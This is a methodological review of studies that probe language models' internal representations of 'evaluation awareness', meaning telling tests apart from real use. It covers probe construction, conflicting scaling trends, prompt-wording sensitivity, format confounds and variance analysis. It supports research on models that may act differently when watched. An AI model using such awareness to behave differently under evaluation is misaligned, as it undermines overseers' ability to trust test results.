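Both studies took their method from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). The method uses about 200 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each with "yes" and "no" as options. The model reads every question twice, once with each answer filled in. One answer indicates a test and the other indicates ordinary use. At each layer, a difference-in-means probe compares the hidden states at the answer token between these two cases.

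The test data look quite different, consisting of 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary requests. Each prompt's score is the average of its token scores. On Llama 3.3 70B, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.816.

To compare models, later studies reduced each one to a single number,

S = maxₗ |AUROCₗ − 0.5|

where l runs over the layers. If three layers have AUROCs of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.62, S is 0.20. It comes from the second layer, where the probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round. S cannot be negative, and it always takes the most extreme layer, so even a meaningless direction will usually score well above 0. Nguyen and colleagues did compare their probe with random directions, which had an AUROC of 0.517. But they tested these only on the layer where the real probe did best, and did not look for the random directions' own best layers.

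### Two studies, conflicting trends

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues published *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, which reported results for 15 chat models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. S tended to rise with model size (correlation 0.60), and the researchers described the trend as a power law that could forecast evaluation awareness in future models.

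The evidence for a power law was weak. Three of the four families had only one or two sizes, so outside Gemma 3 the trend relied mostly on comparisons between families. Chaudhary and colleagues also left the Qwen2.5 models out of the main analysis. S did not rise with size in that family, and they cited reports that Qwen models had seen benchmark data during training. Leaving out a family partly because of its results makes the remaining trend look more regular. They also found that GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives, an early sign that S depends on how the researcher presents the prompts.

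In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen2.5 and sampled more sizes within each family. In the table, depth runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 |
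| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 |

AUROC fell with size in Gemma 2 and showed no steady trend in Qwen2.5. The highest score came from a 1-billion-parameter model. Manek concluded that no universal power law relates AUROC to model size, and that the best layer to probe moves from late in the network to early as models grow.

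Neither pattern reproduced well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to 36 model variants. From Gemma 2 2B to 9B, AUROC rose in both the base versions (0.675 to 0.755) and the chat versions (0.687 to 0.707), whereas Manek found that it fell. The probe worked best at the fourth layer of the 9B models, while Manek's worked best almost at the last. In Qwen3-14B, switching on "thinking" mode moved the best layer from 33 to 6, although the two modes use the same weights and AUROC hardly changed (0.684 and 0.696).

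### Changing only the wording

Noël's *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (August 2026) tested how much S depends on the prompts that define the direction. Noël wrote six texts that announce an evaluation and six that describe ordinary use, and placed the same tasks under each. Pairing every evaluation text with every ordinary-use text gave 36 wordings, and so 36 directions per model. Noël then calculated S for four Qwen2.5 models on the usual 400 test prompts.

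The table shows three of the 36 wordings. All three use the same evaluation text, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors.

| Ordinary-use text | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

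Testing a single wording would suggest that awareness grows with size if it were the first, or shrinks if it were the third. Across all 36 wordings, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive and 15 negative.

Correlations over four points vary a lot by chance, so the range alone is weak evidence. Each of the six evaluation texts gave positive correlations with some ordinary-use texts and negative ones with others, but this is also likely by chance. If each sign were a coin toss, one evaluation text would produce both signs with probability 1 − 2(½)⁶ = 0.97, and all six would do so with probability 0.83.

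Noël got better evidence by splitting the test prompts into random halves and fitting a slope for each wording on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at r = 0.776. Half a test set gives noisier results than a whole one, and the standard correction for this, 2r/(1 + r), raises the correlation to 0.874. The slopes are therefore a reproducible effect of the wording, not noise from the choice of test prompts. However, both halves used the same four models, so the same wording could give a different slope on other models.

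The directions also changed with the wording. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Between different wordings, the average was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Still, about 27 percent of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

Noël attributes the published disagreement to wording, because both studies' correlations fall within the range of the 36. This argument is weak because the range covers nearly every possible correlation. Both studies also took their contrast questions unchanged from Nguyen and colleagues, so those questions cannot explain the disagreement. The studies tested different models, however, and may have processed the prompts differently. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a size trend found with one wording may not hold with another.

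### How much of the score belongs to the model

To measure how much S reflects the model, Noël used generalizability theory, a 1972 method for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices. It splits the variance of the scores into a part for each source (models, wordings and test items) and each interaction between them.

Interactions between model and wording make models hard to compare. If a second wording adds 0.05 to every model's score, the added variance doesn't change their ranking. But if model A scores 0.20 with the first wording and 0.10 with the second, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20, both average 0.15, and which one looks more aware depends entirely on the wording. In that case, all the variance comes from the interaction.

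In the Qwen2.5 data, differences between models accounted for 0.8 percent of the variance. The interaction between model and wording was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and test items. The smallest model scored highest with 11 wordings, and the largest model scored highest with 14.

These components determine how reliably a study can rank models. With k wordings and n blocks of test items,

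reliability = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn))

where σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘw and σ²ₘᵢ are the interactions of model with wording and with items, and σ²ᵣ is the remainder. A reliability of 1 means that differences in the average scores come only from the models. With one wording, reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, because they leave σ²ₘw/k unchanged. Unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

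A common target is 0.8. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for the number of wordings gives

k = (σ²ₘw + σ²ᵣ/n) / (σ²ₘ/4 − σ²ₘᵢ/n)

For example, if σ²ₘ = 4, σ²ₘw = 6, σ²ₘᵢ/n = 0.2 and the remainder is zero, then k = 6/0.8 = 7.5, so the study needs eight wordings. If σ²ₘᵢ/n is more than a quarter of σ²ₘ, the denominator is negative and no number of wordings is enough. This happened with Qwen2.5, where the limit of 0.541 implies that σ²ₘᵢ/n was about 0.85 times σ²ₘ.

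Noël's recommendation of about nine wordings assumes larger differences between models than the experiment found. It uses the spread of Manek's published scores for these four models, 0.102, but their averages over the 36 wordings differed by only 0.023. For four OLMo-2 models, whose scores differed more, the measured components gave a requirement of ten wordings. Both calculations treat the wordings as independent, but the 36 wordings came from only 12 texts. Accounting for the shared texts lowers the reliability of the full Qwen2.5 design from 0.629 to 0.257 and raises the requirement from nine wordings to 56 evaluation texts.

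Details that papers rarely report also affected the results. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis that all fitted the published description but differed in details such as which tokens to average over and how the file marked line breaks. When Noël added the choice of version to the variance analysis, it accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance, more than any other source. At one point in the project, changing only the line breaks reversed the sign of a main result.

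### Format in the test set

A bag-of-words classifier separated the 400 test prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The prompts labelled as tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words like "choices" and "write" predict the label. Noël points out that the classifier was trained on labels from this set and the probes were not, so their scores are not comparable. Still, the result shows that format almost fully determines the label, so any direction that responds to format will score well, whether or not it has anything to do with evaluation.

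To measure this effect, Noël randomly swapped which answer counted as indicating a test in Manek's contrast questions, so that the resulting directions had no consistent meaning. With the same rule of taking the best layer, their average S was between 70 and 116 percent of Manek's published S for the four Qwen2.5 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the published S was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another. Manek's released code contains both formats and does not indicate which one produced the published numbers. No model scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless directions with both formats, though one did with the first and two others did with the second.

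### What survived, and the limits of the reanalysis

The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported remained after the only correction Noël could apply. Noël estimated how much S gains by chance from taking the best of many layers, and subtracted that amount from each model's score. The gain was typically 30 percent of the reported score, but it hardly increased with model size, so the correlation fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. Noël did not make the stricter comparison with meaningless directions, which would have required running all 15 models, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. The trend also depends on one set of contrast questions and on test prompts that differ in format.

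Manek's finding about depth held up less well. When Noël resampled the data, the best layer typically moved across 26 percent of the network, and in one case across 83 percent. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data can change which one scores highest. The best depth may still shift with model size, but comparing a single best layer per model cannot show whether it does.

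The figure of 0.8 percent comes from four models in one family. Noël later repeated the experiment on two more families:

| Family | Sizes | Range of correlations | Positive | Variance from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

Changing the wording could reverse the trend in every family, but the share of the variance due to differences between models differed widely across families. Most wordings gave a positive correlation between S and model size in all three families, which would fit a weak upward trend.

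The reanalysis also differs from the published studies in how it builds directions. Each of Noël's directions uses one fixed text for all tasks, while the published contrast set contains about 200 differently worded questions. In Noël's data, the direction from a single task had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the direction from the full set, but in the published set it was 0.138. Averaging over the published questions may therefore cancel some of the effect of wording, so the 0.8 percent does not apply directly to the published studies. It probably does not cancel all of the effect, since Nguyen and colleagues built directions from six contrast sets for the same 70-billion-parameter model and got AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829.

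### Separating format from purpose

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, March 2026) varied the format and the purpose of prompts independently. The test prompts in a casual format were opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. For ordinary requests in a benchmark format, Devbunova had a language model rewrite real user requests as multiple-choice questions or word problems. The table shows the percentage of prompts that logistic regression probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

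| Probe's training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Ordinary, casual format | Ordinary, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and casual requests | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The first probe had learned to recognise benchmark format. Prompt length does not explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the probe's training prompts. Rewriting requests in a formal tone without changing their structure also had almost no effect.

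Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the purpose of the prompts, but it could instead have learned to recognise their sources. All the casual test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, and one language model had rewritten all the ordinary requests in benchmark format. Testing the probe on prompts from new sources would show which it had learned.

Balancing the format can also change a size trend. Nayan and colleagues tested their difference-in-means probes on Devbunova's prompts as well as on the usual test set. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the best AUROCs were:

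| Test prompts | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test set | 0.680 | 0.755 | 0.810 |
| Format and purpose varied separately | 0.745 | 0.673 | 0.728 |

The steady rise on the usual test set disappeared, but in Gemma 2, AUROC still rose from 0.631 for the 2B chat model to 0.718 for the 9B chat model.

Nayan and colleagues also report that a logistic regression probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 when they added text before or after each of the usual test prompts. They take this as evidence that the signal does not depend on format, but the prompts still contained the wording that separates the two classes.

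Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, took another approach and defined the direction using 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in phrases such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". They tested it on real user requests and on prompts from an honesty benchmark. In all six of their models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer.

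This is good evidence that the direction captures more than an arbitrary one would. But the researchers matched only the pairs they used to build the direction. The test prompts still differed in topic, style and length, as Heidari and colleagues acknowledge.

In their largest model, Nemotron3-49B, the result also depended heavily on the choice of token. At the last token, AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance after that. When they averaged over all tokens, it was about 0.3 in the middle layers, so the probe separated the two kinds of prompt but in the wrong direction. A cut-off set on two other benchmarks then gave worse-than-chance accuracy on the honesty benchmark. S would not show this reversal, because it is the same for an AUROC of 0.3 as for 0.7.

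A high score on one benchmark can mislead even without a reversal. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), one contrast-based direction scored 0.931 on one benchmark, but every such direction had a median score between 0.45 and 0.56 across four benchmarks.

Models of different sizes may also rely on different cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Format and artificial-looking details accounted for over 90 percent of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, but about 60 percent of those given by models with 12 to 14 billion. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but if they are, a test set whose prompts can be classified by format alone measures something different in small models than in large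 ones.

### Checks for a size comparison

This case adds several checks to those for comparing probes across model sizes:

- Write several texts for each side of the contrast, combine them in all pairs, and report the size trend for every pair. Ten wordings is a reasonable minimum, but the number needed depends on how much the models differ. Asking models directly raises the same problem, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses a pool of 20 questions for that purpose.
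- When repeating random-label controls at each size, let the resulting directions use their own best layer too. Report their spread as well as their average.
- Use test prompts in which format and label vary independently, and include sources that the probe has not seen.
- Resample the data and report how often each layer comes first. Give the AUROC with its sign, so that a reversal between test sets is visible.
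- Publish the exact prompts, chat template, token selection and code. Decide which model families to include before looking at their trends.
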